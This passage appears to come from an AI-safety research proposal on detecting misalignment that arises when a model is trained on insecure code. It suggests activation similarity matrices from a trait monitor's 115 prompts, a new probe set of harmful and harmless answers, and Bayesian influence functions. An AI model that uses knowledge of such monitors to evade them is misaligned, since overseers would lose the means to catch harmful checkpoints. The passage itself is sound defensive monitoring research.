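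Researchers could run the simplest missing test with almost no new data, by computing a similarity matrix from the activations that the trait monitor already records for its 115 prompts (6,555 pairs). They could then check whether the matrix reveals any harmful checkpoints that other signals miss. They would have to keep the individual activations instead of only their average. Because the 115 prompts are neutral, a second probe set should include insecure code, the same code with a legitimate purpose, and matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers on other subjects.

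That second set would also suit the loss-based methods. The question here is how training on insecure code affects answers on other topics. The Bayesian influence function fits this better than the loss kernel because, as Adam and colleagues note, it runs in one direction, from training examples to held-out ones. It would be useful only if the influence changed before the loss on those harmful answers did.
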